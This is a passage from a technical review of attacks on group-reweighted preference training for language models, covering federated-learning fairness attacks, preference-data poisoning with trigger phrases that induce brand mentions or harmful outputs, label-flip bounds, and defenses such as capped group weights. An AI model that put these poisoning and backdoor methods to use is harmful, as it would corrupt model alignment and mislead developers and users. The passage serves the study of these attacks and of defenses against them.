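With q-FFL at q = 5, the largest constant erased almost all of the model's gain from the other client's data. AFL lost a little under two thirds of that gain, and q-FFL at q = 0.1 lost almost none. The whole range is only 2.2 percentage points, however, so the experiment is stronger evidence that a client can capture the weight than that this causes serious harm.

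The attacker's own accuracy also fell, presumably because the model overfitted to a few hundred records. A client that inflated its loss to get better service would therefore get worse service. This wouldn't deter an attacker who only wants to reduce other clients' influence.

The constants for the two rules are on different scales because AFL used the average loss per person, while the algorithm for q-FFL used each client's total loss. The non-PhD client had 78 times as many people as the PhD client. For the PhD client's 413 people, a constant of 5,000 is about 12 per person. A constant of 1,000, or about 2.4 per person, had no visible effect with q = 5. No set of preference labels could keep a group's average loss 12 above everyone else's for long.

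AFL was much more sensitive. A constant of 0.01 made no difference, but 0.1 lowered overall accuracy by almost a point. An attacker might well achieve a lead of 0.1 with preference labels, since the earlier estimates for a self-contradictory group among noisy human annotators ranged from 0.06 to 0.24.

For the scaling attack, Hu and colleagues divided CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, among 100 clients and let one of them multiply its loss. The attack affected every method that used updates at their original length, q-FFL most of all.

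### What FedMGDA+ ignores

As a remedy, Hu and colleagues propose FedMGDA+, which builds on the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA). AFL is designed to lower the highest loss, whereas MGDA uses the step in each round that most helps whichever client improves least. If a client adds 100 to its loss, the loss is 100 higher both before and after the step, so the improvement is unchanged.

If this step is small, the server can find it without using the losses. It chooses the weights that make the weighted average of the clients' updates as short as possible, then moves the model along that average. If the updates are exact gradients, a small enough step in this direction doesn't raise any participating client's loss.

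Multiplying a loss would still lengthen the client's update, so FedMGDA+ first scales every update to a length of 1. It also keeps each client's weight within a fixed distance, epsilon, of its starting value. An epsilon of zero fixes the weights, and an epsilon of 1 removes the limit. In the Adult experiment, overall accuracy under FedMGDA+ was 83.24% whatever constant the attacker added, as the algebra implies.

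FedMGDA+ does not stop an attacker from sending an update that points the wrong way. Suppose nine honest clients all send the same update and a tenth sends its reverse. The shortest weighted average is then zero, with half of the weight on the attacker, and the model stops moving. Any client can block training this way because the method avoids steps that raise any participant's loss. If each client starts with a weight of 0.1 and epsilon limits the change in each weight to 0.05, the attacker's weight can't exceed 0.15, and the model moves at 70% of full speed.

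Self-contradictory preferences could have the same effect on plain MGDA. If the attacker's group labels each pair both ways, the two labels cancel at the reference policy, so the group's exact gradient is zero. MGDA chooses the weights that make the average gradient shortest, which it can do by putting all the weight on that group. Training could then stop at the reference policy, even if the honest groups could improve without affecting the attacker's pairs. Scaling updates to length 1 doesn't solve this, because with small random samples it would magnify the noise left in the attacker's update.

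### Poisoned labels and personal models

*Ditto* (Li, Hu et al., 2021) tested poisoned data rather than false loss reports, so its experiments are more relevant to preference labels. The fair method in these tests was tilted empirical risk minimization (TERM), which weights each client in proportion to exp(t × its current loss). Setting t to zero gives ordinary averaging, and a very large t gives AFL. GR-DPO's weights have the same form but use cumulative losses.

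The researchers corrupted the labels of 20%, 50% or 80% of clients and measured accuracy on the honest clients. They flipped the labels in two-class tasks and replaced them with uniformly random ones in the others. Random labels are the closest match to self-contradictory preferences, because a model can memorize them but can't predict them. The table covers tests on vehicle sensor data and on images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), handwritten characters (FEMNIST) and faces (CelebA), all with t = 1.

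| Dataset | Averaging, 20% corrupted | TERM, 20% corrupted | Averaging, 50% corrupted | TERM, 50% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.7% | 75.1% | 85.5% | 63.7% |
| FEMNIST | 77.3% | 63.6% | 72.7% | 56.2% |
| CelebA | 81.0% | 72.4% | 53.5% | 50.9% |
| Vehicle | 84.7% | 72.1% | 64.3% | 57.2% |

On clean data, the two methods were within a percentage point of each other on all four datasets. With 20% of the clients corrupted, TERM was 9 to 15 points less accurate. Its accuracy fell further as the researchers raised t, and they conclude that fair methods overfit to the corrupted clients. But on a fifth dataset, for tagging Stack Overflow posts, the two methods scored almost the same with up to half of the clients corrupted. On the vehicle data with 80% of clients corrupted, TERM did better, at 40.4% compared with 26.0%.

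The effect on preference training would probably be weaker at first. Random labels over ten classes have a minimum loss of 2.30, compared with 0.69 for contradictory preferences. If honest clients had a loss of 0.30, TERM with t = 1 would give each corrupted client 7.4 times the weight of an honest one. If a fifth of the clients were corrupted, they would hold 65% of the total weight. A lead of 0.29 in loss, as in the five-group example, would multiply a group's weight by only 1.3. The multiple could still grow much higher under GR-DPO as the lead accumulates.

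The same tests included FedMGDA+, which limits the length of client updates. The results fit that design, which guards against enlarged updates but does little about bad labels. When half of the Fashion-MNIST clients had poisoned labels, FedMGDA+ scored 87.4%, barely above the 85.5% for averaging. When the same share of clients enlarged their updates instead, FedMGDA+ scored 86.9% and averaging scored 27.5%.

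Ditto, the method that Li and colleagues propose, gives each client a personal model. The client trains it on its own data with a penalty, lambda / 2 times the squared distance between the personal model and the shared one. If the task is to estimate a single number, the solution is

personal estimate = (own estimate + lambda × shared estimate) / (1 + lambda)

With a lambda of 1, an attack that shifts the shared estimate by 10 shifts the personal one by 5. Li and colleagues prove that, in this simple setting, one value of lambda gives both the lowest average error and the most even errors across honest clients. The best lambda is smaller when a client has more data of its own, when honest clients have less in common, and when there are more attackers or they are further from the rest.

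With half of the clients corrupted, Ditto scored 93.7% on Fashion-MNIST, 76.2% on FEMNIST, 71.4% on CelebA and 82.7% on the vehicle data, higher than both averaging and TERM on all four datasets. The researchers helped Ditto somewhat by assuming that each client could tell whether an attack was strong and, when it was, letting the client choose from smaller values of lambda.

A preference trainer could do something similar by giving each declared group its own version of the model. But small groups, which reweighting is supposed to help, have the least data to train their own version on, and anyone who declares no group would still get the shared model.

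### Later attacks on fairness and accuracy

A personal model limits the harm from other clients' data but not from the client's own. In *FedTilt*, Zhang, Mares De La Cruz and Wang (2025) corrupted 30% of the pixels in 30% of the training images in every round. Ditto's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 34.8% on Fashion-MNIST and from 74.2% to 52.7% on CIFAR-10. The exact figures should be read with some caution, because corruption hardly affected averaging on CIFAR-10 and slightly raised its score on Fashion-MNIST. The test also used damaged images rather than hostile labels.

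FedTilt extends TERM by using separate values of t for clients, classes within a client, and individual examples. A positive t gives more weight to high losses, and a negative t gives less. When the data was corrupted, the researchers chose a negative t for classes in all three datasets, which reduces the weight of the classes where the model performs worst. They conclude that no setting gives both the best fairness and the best robustness.

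Attackers can damage fairness without inflating any loss. *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack in which a fifth of the clients swapped the recorded race of everyone in their part of COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending. When clients had different mixes of data, the swap widened the gap between racial groups in the rate of correct positive predictions. The gap rose from 0.15 to 0.41 under averaging with a fairness correction, while accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. Under FairFed, a method designed to keep the gap small, it rose from 0.07 to 0.33. False group labels alone can therefore undo a fairness method, and a developer who watches only accuracy might not notice.

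When the attackers also forged their updates, accuracy under these two methods fell to between 50% and 60%. GuardFed, the proposed defense, kept accuracy above 65% and the difference below 0.06 in all the COMPAS tests. It drops updates that produce unfair predictions or diverge from a reference model. The server trains that model on a small set of clean data and synthetic copies. A preference trainer would struggle to get clean data from a group that an attacker controls, and filtering with a reference model trained on other people's preferences could exclude a sincere minority.

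*FUSE* (2026) addresses malicious clients under q-FFL. Its results suggest that the rule can be unstable even without an attack. With plain averaging of the weighted updates, q-FFL scored 63.8 on average with a standard deviation of 34.5. A trimmed mean, which discards extreme values, raised the score to 80.3 and cut the standard deviation to 0.5. Under one of the attacks, though, the trimmed mean scored 25.5, compared with 44.1 for plain averaging.

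### How many clients an attacker can control

Most of these experiments give the attacker a fifth of the clients or more. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that this is unrealistic for large systems. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so a quarter of its clients would be 250 million phones. The paper puts the practical limit for data poisoning at about 0.1% of clients. At that rate, its strongest attacks lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6% to 85.1%, even though the server used plain averaging with no defense.

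The effect is small partly because the server samples few clients. If it draws 50 per round and 0.1% are malicious, about 95% of rounds include no attacker. Data poisoning is also less flexible than forging an update. An attacker who controls a phone can send any update, but poisoned data can produce only the gradients that some input and label would give. This limit on gradients applies equally to preference labels.

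The sampling argument doesn't apply to GR-DPO, because the factor N / N_g makes up for how rarely training draws pairs from a small group. For the same reason, limiting how much data each participant can contribute, which Shejwalkar and colleagues found very effective, would not limit the weight of a group that an attacker already controls. They also didn't test rules that set weights from losses. Under averaging, one client among thousands has a tiny fixed weight, but under AFL it could in principle take nearly all the weight.

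The 0.1% limit also depends on how easily an attacker can create accounts. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume large systems protect themselves against mass fake accounts. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) prices fake clients at a dollar each. In its tests on handwritten characters with 3,400 honest clients, adding 378 fake ones lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. In preference training, the relevant number is the attacker's share of one declared group, which can be much larger than their share of all annotators.

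### Reported and computed losses

A federated server can't see its clients' data, so it depends on what they report. Shi, Yu and Leung (2021), in *Towards Fairness-Aware Federated Learning*, list client honesty among the field's simplifying assumptions and note that some systems trust clients' reports of how much data they have and how good it is. Servers often weight clients by dataset size, and *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) describes how an attacker can gain weight just by claiming to have more data.

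False loss reports are less effective when the server can check them against other information. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) tests a rule that gives clients more weight for reporting a low loss and less weight if their updates point away from everyone else's. Of 200 clients, 40% sent nearly reversed updates and understated their losses. Their average weight still fell from 0.005 to below 0.0001 within about 30 rounds, and the false reports delayed this by only about six rounds.

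A preference trainer counts the pairs and computes each loss from the submitted labels, so it doesn't have to rely on reported losses. An attacker cannot add a constant of 0.1 or 5,000 to the loss and can raise it only through the submitted data.

Contradictory pairs are the nearest substitute for adding a constant to the reported loss, because their average loss can't fall below 0.69. A constant of 0.1 noticeably affected AFL. To raise the group's loss by that much, 14% of its pairs would have to be contradictory if the model had already learned the rest, or 34% if the rest still had a loss of 0.40.

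An attacker who inflates the loss with contradictory pairs has less data left to steer the model than a federated client, which can report a false loss and use all of its data for steering. The contradictory pairs also stay in a dataset that the trainer can read, so they leave evidence of the attack.

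## What attacks on preference data have shown

Since 2024, researchers have steered language models by poisoning 0.5% to 5% of their preference data. Most of these attacks taught the model something that the honest labels didn't contradict, such as mentioning a brand or misbehaving after an unusual phrase. False labels that contradicted honest ones on ordinary prompts were much less effective. None of these experiments used group weights, so they show what an attacker could achieve without exploiting reweighting.

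### Behavior that the honest data doesn't oppose

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a chosen name, such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer, in a positive or negative light. They added new pairs in which the winning response usually mentioned the name, which takes more control over the data than setting labels does. The poisoned pairs made up 1% of a dataset of 349,000 pairs drawn from Reddit votes, and 4.6% of the 44,000 pairs in the helpfulness part of Anthropic-HH. The researchers trained a reward model on each poisoned dataset, then trained a language model for three rounds on whichever of its own responses the reward model scored highest.

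On average, the poisoned reward models scored responses with the name above the original winners 80% to 95% of the time. Their accuracy on clean pairs hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would have missed the attack. Baumgärtner and colleagues ran 24 attacks, covering six names, two sentiments and two datasets. They count 18 as successes, meaning that the wanted mentions increased from round to round and ended up in at least 10% of responses. In ten of the 12 attempts at positive mentions, the share of responses containing them reached 95% or more. The poison also went into an earlier stage in which the model learns to imitate winning responses, so these results can't be attributed to the preference pairs alone.

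Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, tested 21 models with DPO. Each attack used a trigger, a short phrase that activates the unwanted behavior. In the first attack, they took 3% of the pairs in Anthropic-HH, added the trigger "What do you think?" to the prompt and rewrote the winning response to mention a name. With the trigger present, mentions rose by an average of 0.7 percentage points in the most resistant model and 82 points in the most vulnerable one. Larger models were not consistently safer.

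The second attack added the trigger to 5% of the pairs in UltraFeedback and reversed their labels. On triggered prompts, helpfulness scores then fell by 21 to 58 points and honesty scores by less than 12. Without the trigger, the models behaved almost normally. This is direct evidence that DPO can learn opposed labels when something in the prompt marks where they apply, as a group name does in GR-DPO.

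One follow-up experiment comes even closer to a setting with declared groups. Fu and colleagues added a line to every prompt stating the current year. The clean pairs, 97% of the data, were dated 2022 or 2023, and the poisoned pairs were dated 2024 or 2025, so each poisoned year made up only 1.5% of the data. After training, Llama-3-8b scored about 63 for helpfulness on prompts with a clean year and 27 on prompts with a poisoned one. In effect, ordinary DPO had fit the labels of two tiny groups and left the two large groups alone. The model also scored 28 and 32 on prompts dated 2026 and 2027, which never appeared in training. A payload tied to one group's name could therefore spread to new groups with similar names, such as the next customer number in a sequence.

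Fu and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned pairs from 0.01% to 5%. They report that the logarithm of a name's frequency rose roughly linearly with this share. In their fitted curves, each additional percentage point of poison multiplied the frequency by about 2 to 6. But the curves are only a rough guide. At 3% poison, one curve predicts that Qwen-1.5-14b will mention Tesla in about 6% of responses, while the main test measured an increase of 65 percentage points. Some other curves exceed 100% before the poison reaches 5%. The curves can't predict what would happen if a group held a fifth of the training objective.

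The choice of loss made a moderate difference. When Fu and colleagues reversed labels in Anthropic-HH, the average drop in score was 30.0 points with DPO, 28.4 with SLiC and 22.7 with IPO, the loss that Ramesh and colleagues used in their survey test. A version of DPO designed for noisy labels did little better than the original, at 28.6. However, models trained with IPO changed more in their behavior on prompts without the trigger than models trained with DPO.

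### False labels that contradict honest ones

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, compared attacks with and without a trigger. They used the harmlessness part of Anthropic-HH, which has 42,537 pairs, and reversed labels so that the more harmful response was marked as preferred. They either picked the pairs at random or used a model trained on the clean data to select the most influential ones. The table shows GPT-4's harmfulness ratings, from 1 to 5, of Llama 2 7B's responses to triggered prompts after five epochs.

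| Share of pairs poisoned | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Their main result is that poisoning 0.5% of the preference data, or about 212 pairs, is enough to compromise DPO. Earlier work found that PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm common in RLHF, required 4% or more. Most of this difference seems to come from selecting which pairs to poison, not from DPO itself. When pairs were chosen at random, DPO also required about 4% poisoned data, which did about as much harm as 0.5% of selected pairs. In the earlier work on PPO, selecting pairs by the gap between their rewards hadn't made the attack more effective.

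The attack was far weaker without a trigger. On Mistral 7B, reversing a carefully selected 25% of the labels had about the same effect as reversing a random 50%. Even random poison with a trigger worked much better than selected poison without one. The likely reason is that no honest labels contradict the false ones on prompts with the trigger. Without a trigger, honest labels on similar prompts contradict the false ones and outnumber them.

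The attack's success also depended on training length and beta. After two epochs, poisoning 0.5% of the data using selected pairs gave a rating of 2.09, barely above the 1.99 for random pairs. Models with a lower beta were easier to poison because a low beta lets the model move further from the reference policy. The conference version of the paper, *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (2025), adds that the poisoned data evaded existing methods for detecting anomalous data.

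An attacker confined to one small group would find it hard to repeat the 0.5% result, because the selection used the whole dataset and a copy of the victim model trained on clean data. The best pairs also differed between models. Llama 2 shared almost none of its top pairs with the other two models, and those two shared only 22% of theirs. With only 50 pairs to choose from, selecting the best ones would gain the attacker little, so the random column is a better estimate of what the attack could achieve.

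In the running example, the attacker's 50 pairs are also 0.5% of the data, a rate at which random poison had no visible effect on Llama 2. But if the trainer gave five groups equal weight, the same 50 pairs would make up 20% of the training objective, five times the share at which random poison did clear harm. It is unclear whether 50 heavily weighted pairs would do as much damage as 2,000 different pairs, because a model might just memorize the 50.

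### How a group weight scales one false label

For models in which training changes only the last layer, the effect of a weight has an exact form. It starts from the fixed gradient shift that *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* proves for one flipped label. The shift is fixed because the pulls of a label and its opposite always have strengths that add up to 1, such as 0.1 and 0.9:

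shift from one flip = beta × (features of one response - features of the other)

Ordinary DPO averages over all N pairs, so one flip moves the average gradient by this vector divided by N. GR-DPO averages within each group and multiplies by the group weight, which makes the shift

(group weight / N_g) × beta × (features of one response - features of the other)

The second shift is longer than the first by a factor equal to the pair's leverage, which is 40 for the 50-pair group at a weight of 0.2.

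The paper also proves a minimum number of flips. At the attacker's target policy, the clean data still produce a gradient that pulls the model away, and the flips have to cancel it. Call the length of this average gradient G. If no response's feature vector is longer than 1, a single flip shifts the gradient by at most 2 × beta / N in ordinary DPO, so the attacker needs at least G × N / (2 × beta) flips. Putting the group weight into the same argument gives

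minimum number of flips = G × N_g / (2 × beta × group weight)

Suppose G is 0.02 and beta is 0.1. In ordinary DPO with 10,000 pairs, the attacker needs at least 1,000 flips but has only 50 labels. With a group weight of 0.2, the minimum falls to 25 flips. Because the attacker can't flip more labels than the group has, the group's weight must be at least G / (2 × beta), or 0.1 here. Below that weight, no choice of labels in the group can reach the target, however many pairs the group contains.

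This calculation holds G fixed, although changing the weights also changes the honest data's influence on training. The result is only a minimum, and meeting it does not guarantee success. The shifts must also add up in the right direction, and some targets cannot be reached with any set of labels. When training updates the whole network, the shift from a flipped label generally depends on the model's current parameters, so both its size and its direction can change during training.

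Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a small beta makes the model more vulnerable. The formula does not contradict this, because the honest pairs' gradients also contain beta, so G shrinks along with it.

Kusaka and colleagues study how to reduce the number of label flips an attack needs. Their reward model has a trainable last layer on top of fixed features, and they treat each label as a probability that the attacker can adjust. If a dataset has 10,000 pairs but the reward model has only 1,000 features, many different patterns of flips lead to the same reward model. An attacker can therefore take any pattern that works and replace it with an equivalent one with the fewest flips. Their experiments confirm that this can significantly reduce the number of flips, mainly when there are few features relative to the amount of data.

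An attacker limited to one small group would usually be unable to choose among equivalent patterns of label flips. If the group has 50 preference pairs and the model has 1,000 features, the pairs' feature differences are usually linearly independent, so no two patterns of flips within the group are equivalent. The attacker can also push the model in only 50 of 1,000 independent directions. A larger group weight makes each push stronger but adds no new directions.

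### Whether the number or the share of false pairs matters

Collecting more honest data can protect a model if an attacker needs to poison a certain share of the data, but not if a certain number of poisoned pairs is enough. None of the preference experiments above shows which is the case. Fu and colleagues and Pathmanathan and colleagues varied the amount of poison in datasets of fixed size, so the number and the share rose together.

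*Best-of-Venom* offers a weak comparison between the number of poisoned pairs and their share of the dataset. Its Reddit dataset contained more poisoned pairs than Anthropic-HH (3,500 compared with 2,000) but a much smaller share. The poisoned reward models preferred the planted responses about 90% and 88% of the time. But reward models trained on the clean Reddit data already preferred those responses 65% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic-HH, so the poison needed to produce a smaller increase on Reddit to reach a similar rate.

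In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) study mathematically how many preference pairs an attacker needs to add. Their attacker knows the whole training setup, can add pairs with any features, and wants to push the model to a target policy. They construct attacks in which the number of added pairs grows in proportion to the size of the clean dataset. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites this as proof that attackers need that many, but the result is an upper bound, so an attack with fewer pairs might exist. Their lower bound for DPO subtracts the number of clean pairs, so when the clean dataset is large enough, the bound is negative and doesn't exclude an attack of any size.

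A small calculation suggests that whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the labels or a fixed number depends on whether honest labels oppose the payload. In the earlier example of a rare topic, 100 honest pairs opposed 50 payload labels, and the best policy under ordinary DPO preferred the payload response 33% of the time. If the trainer doubled the dataset with the same mix of topics, 200 honest pairs would oppose the payload, and the attacker would need 100 labels, the same share, to get the same result. If no honest pair touched the topic, doubling the dataset would add no opposition, and 50 labels might be enough at any size. The experiments fit this pattern. Triggers and brand names worked at poisoning rates of a few percent or less, while reversed labels without a trigger had to compete with honest ones.

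Equal fixed group weights change the first case. Each group's share of the objective stays the same when the dataset doubles, so the best policy still prefers the payload response 96% of the time. More honest data from other groups would no longer dilute the attack, so the trainer would have to collect honest data from the attacker's own group.

### Labelers who exaggerate

Some labelers may submit false preferences to gain more influence over the model rather than to damage it. A rule that favors the worst-served group can give them a reason to exaggerate.

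*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the worst-group idea to RLHF. It fits a separate reward model for each group. At every step of reinforcement learning, it finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current model and trains toward that group's reward alone. The groups come from clustering labelers by their preferences, but the procedure would also work with declared groups.

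In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated labelers wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training with a single reward model produced positive reviews that ignored the preference for brevity, while MaxMin-RLHF served both groups. A larger test used Tulu2-7B and labelers simulated by GPT-4. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model predicted only 42% of the minority's preferences correctly, which is worse than guessing. The test of MaxMin-RLHF seems to have used groups of equal size, so the fairest comparison is with a single reward model trained on an equal mix. On one pair of groups, MaxMin-RLHF beat the original model in 57.5% and 60% of comparisons, and the single reward model did so in 56% and 52%.

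To measure how well a group is served, GR-DPO uses the loss on the group's labels and MaxMin-RLHF uses the reward the group appears to receive. Self-contradictory labels affect the two methods very differently. In MaxMin-RLHF, the reward model that best fits evenly split labels gives both responses the same reward, so training toward the attacker's group teaches the language model nothing.

A group with contradictory labels might still cause harm, depending on how the trainer compares rewards between groups. Preference labels determine only the differences between rewards, so the trainer can add any constant to one group's rewards. If the trainer sets each group's average reward to zero under the reference policy, the contradictory group stays at zero whatever the model does, and it becomes the worst-off group once all the others gain. From then on, only the penalty for drifting from the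 reference policy affects training, and it pulls the model back toward that policy. With a different constant, the trainer might never select the contradictory group at all. Contradictory labels can at worst stall this method but can't steer it, so a labeler who wants influence would do better to exaggerate their preferences.

Labelers can exaggerate a preference even though each label is a single bit, because the Bradley-Terry model infers the strength of a preference from how consistently they choose it. If a labeler slightly prefers one style and honestly chooses it in 60% of comparisons, the implied reward difference is 0.4. If the labeler instead chooses it in 99% of comparisons, the implied difference is 4.6.

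*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof, meaning that a labeler can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences. The counterexample has two labelers and two possible responses, and the trainer learns each labeler's reported rewards exactly.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
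| Labeler 1, true reward | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Labeler 2, true reward | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| Labeler 1, exaggerated reward | 0 | 0.75 |

If both labelers are honest, the lowest reward is 0.50 with response A and 0.375 with response B, so the method chooses A. If labeler 1 falsely reports that A is worthless, the lowest reported reward with A falls to zero and the method switches to B. Labeler 1's true reward rises from 0.50 to 0.75, and labeler 2's falls to 0.375.

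A language model can also alternate between responses, which the counterexample leaves out. The best mixture for the reported rewards uses B 57% of the time and gives labeler 1 a true reward of 0.64. Labeler 1 still gains by exaggerating, but less than in the counterexample.

The same tactic would backfire under GR-DPO once the model had learned the labels. A group whose labels split 60–40 has a loss floor of 0.67, while one whose labels split 99–1 has a floor of 0.06, so exaggerating lowers the group's loss and eventually its weight. Because dishonest labelers gain influence by exaggerating under MaxMin-RLHF but by labeling inconsistently under GR-DPO, a check for suspiciously inconsistent groups would miss those most likely to exploit MaxMin-RLHF.

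Averaging rewards doesn't remove the incentive to misreport preferences either. Kleine Buening and colleagues also study a method that maximizes the average reward across labelers. In their worst case, one labeler claims to care about a feature that matters to no one, and the method picks an option nearly worthless to everybody.

### The price of a strategyproof rule

Making a method fully strategyproof can greatly reduce the total reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labelers, the total under any strategyproof method can be as little as 1/k of the best possible. Their proof builds on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory: when there are at least three options, a strategyproof voting rule without randomness must either follow a single voter or choose between only two of the options.

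Suppose five labelers each have a favorite response that is worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else. All five also share a second choice worth 0.99 to each, for a total value of 4.95. A rule that follows one labeler picks that labeler's favorite, which has a total value of about 1. A rule restricted to two fixed options might exclude the shared choice. Choosing randomly among such rules doesn't help in the worst case. The theorem assumes that people's preferences can take any form, so a method can do better if those preferences have more structure.

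Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that estimates how much each labeler values each feature of a response, takes each feature's median across labelers, and picks the policy that does best under cautious estimates of those medians. Suppose four labelers value a feature at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and a fifth dislikes it. If the fifth reports -1, the median is 0.4. Reporting -10 instead leaves the median unchanged but lowers the average from 0.2 to -1.6. With the median, the fifth labeler therefore gains nothing by exaggerating, and falsely claiming to like the feature could only raise the median, which this labeler doesn't want.

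The method is approximately strategyproof under three main conditions:

- Each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of known features.
- The model can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others.
- The labeler's pairs cover the full range of things the model might do.

The most a labeler can gain by misreporting then shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so four times as many labels halve the limit. The second condition is doubtful for language models, since more detailed answers are usually longer. The third is a problem if an attacker writes the prompts, because the proof assumes that labelers can't change which pairs they see.

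Using a median also defeats much of the purpose of group weights. If three of five groups like a feature and two dislike it, the median favors the feature, however strongly the other two dislike it. This protects the model from one hostile group, but it also keeps a sincere minority from getting any special weight. The guarantee on overall quality is also weak when there are only a few groups, because part of the error shrinks only as the number of labelers grows.

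*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes two exactly strategyproof alternatives, again assuming that people's preferences are weighted sums of known features. One holds a separate vote on each choice between two responses and counts only the direction of each vote, not its strength, so exaggerating a preference has no effect. Two contradictory votes from the same group would cancel out, so the group would have no influence on that choice. The other method picks a labeler at random and follows that person's preferences.

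Strategyproofness wouldn't stop an attacker. It ensures that honest reporting is a labeler's best strategy, but an attacker who truly wants the model to promote a brand can report that preference honestly. A strategyproof rule would then give the attacker as much influence as any other labeler with the same preference.

### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published an experiment that attacks adaptive group weights in preference training. The poisoning experiments used methods without such weights, and Jian and Yang turned group reweighting off for their poisoning test. Ramesh and colleagues and Chakraborty and colleagues tested methods that favor the worst-served group, but without an attacker. Kleine Buening and colleagues came closest by proving that a labeler can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF, but the proof involves no training run.

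No one has yet measured the two things that determine how dangerous the attack is: how much weight a self-contradictory group would gain in an actual DPO run, and whether a few dozen heavily weighted pairs can change a language model as much as thousands of ordinary ones.

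## Defenses that change the weighting rule

The attack relies on GR-DPO letting a group's weight rise as far as 1 and adjusting it in response to the group's whole loss, including the part that no model can remove. A trainer could therefore limit how far the weights move or change the signal that moves them. Of these rules, researchers have tested only FedMGDA+ and capped MGDA against an attacker, both in federated learning. The estimates below for the other rules come from the same toy model as before.

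### Limiting how much weight changes hands

In TPO, Jian and Yang keep the group weights within a set distance, called the radius, of the groups' shares of the data:

1/2 × (|weight 1 - share 1| + |weight 2 - share 2| + ...) ≤ radius

Weights and shares both sum to 1, so some groups can gain weight only if others lose it, and the radius is the maximum total weight that can move between groups. With a radius of 0.1, a group with 0.5% of the data can reach a weight of 10.5%, or 21 times its share. The attacker's leverage in the running example of 50 pairs among 10,000 is therefore at most 21, compared with 40 under equal fixed weights and 200 with no limit.

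This would prevent most of the stall that self-contradictory labels can cause. The honest groups together always keep at least 89.5% of the weight, whereas in the toy model they have only 18% after 1,000 updates. However, if the gaps between groups persist, the rule takes weight from the group with the lowest loss first, so an honest group with 3% of the data could lose all its weight.

Because the radius is an absolute amount, it restrains small groups the least relative to their size. With a radius of 0.1, a group with 0.1% of the data can grow to 101 times its share, but a group with 20% can grow only to 1.5 times. Jian and Yang tried radii of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, which would give the 50-pair group a maximum leverage of 3, 11, 21 and 41, respectively.

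The limit also applies to an honest group that the model neglects. In the earlier example of 90 majority labels and 10 minority ones, the worst-group solution gives each side half of the weight and a loss of 0.69. With a radius of 0.1, the minority's weight can't exceed 0.2, so its loss falls only from 2.30 to 1.61. Raising that cap to half would require a radius of 0.4, which would also let the 50-pair attacker reach 40.5% of the weight.

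Jian and Yang tested the method on a small benchmark of emotional texts. Its six groups each made up between 3% and 40% of the training data but had equal shares of one of the test sets. Reweighting the training mix to equal shares would take a radius of 0.32, larger than any they tried. With only group reweighting switched on, one model's worst-group accuracy on that test set was 76.8%, compared with 76.2% under ordinary DPO. Another model scored 83.4% under both methods. Changing the radius also had little effect. A tight limit on the radius would have done the honest groups little harm in this test, but mainly because reweighting did little for them.

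TPO also penalizes confident margins, which would weaken the attack. It adds a constant, r, times the margin to the loss on any pair whose margin is positive, which is equivalent to assuming that up to a share r of the labels could be wrong. With an r of 0.1, the loss floor rises from zero to 0.33 for a group whose labels all agree, and from 0.56 to 0.63 for a group with a 75–25 split. The floor for evenly split labels stays at 0.69, because the best margin there is zero and the penalty doesn't apply. The attacker's lead over honest groups with a 75–25 split would therefore fall from 0.13 to 0.06, and getting half of the weight would take about 2,200 full updates, up from 1,060. But the model would also learn the honest groups' preferences less firmly, at 67.5% instead of 75%.

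Jian and Yang used only this penalty when they tested random label flips and flips targeted at the pairs with the largest reward gaps. With targeted flips at the higher poisoning rates, the penalty outperformed ordinary DPO and two methods designed for noisy labels. There has been no comparable test of the radius.

### Mixing in the average loss

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-group objective may be too conservative, and they offer a trade-off parameter that mixes it with the average loss. If a share t of the objective goes to the worst-group loss and the rest to the average, then

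weight of a group = t × adaptive weight + (1 - t) × share of the data

With t = 0.1, the 50-pair group can't exceed 10.45%, almost the same limit as in TPO with a radius of 0.1. Unlike in TPO, every other group keeps at least 90% of the weight it would have in ordinary DPO. The honest group with 3% of the data would keep 2.7%, even if it had the lowest loss.

Giving the average loss even a small weight in the objective also breaks the tie that makes the stall possible, because a policy that serves the honest groups well then scores better than the reference policy.

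Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of the parameter for particular applications to future work. An attacker makes that choice harder, because the setting that helps a neglected group most also gives the attacker the most weight.

### Limiting each group's weight

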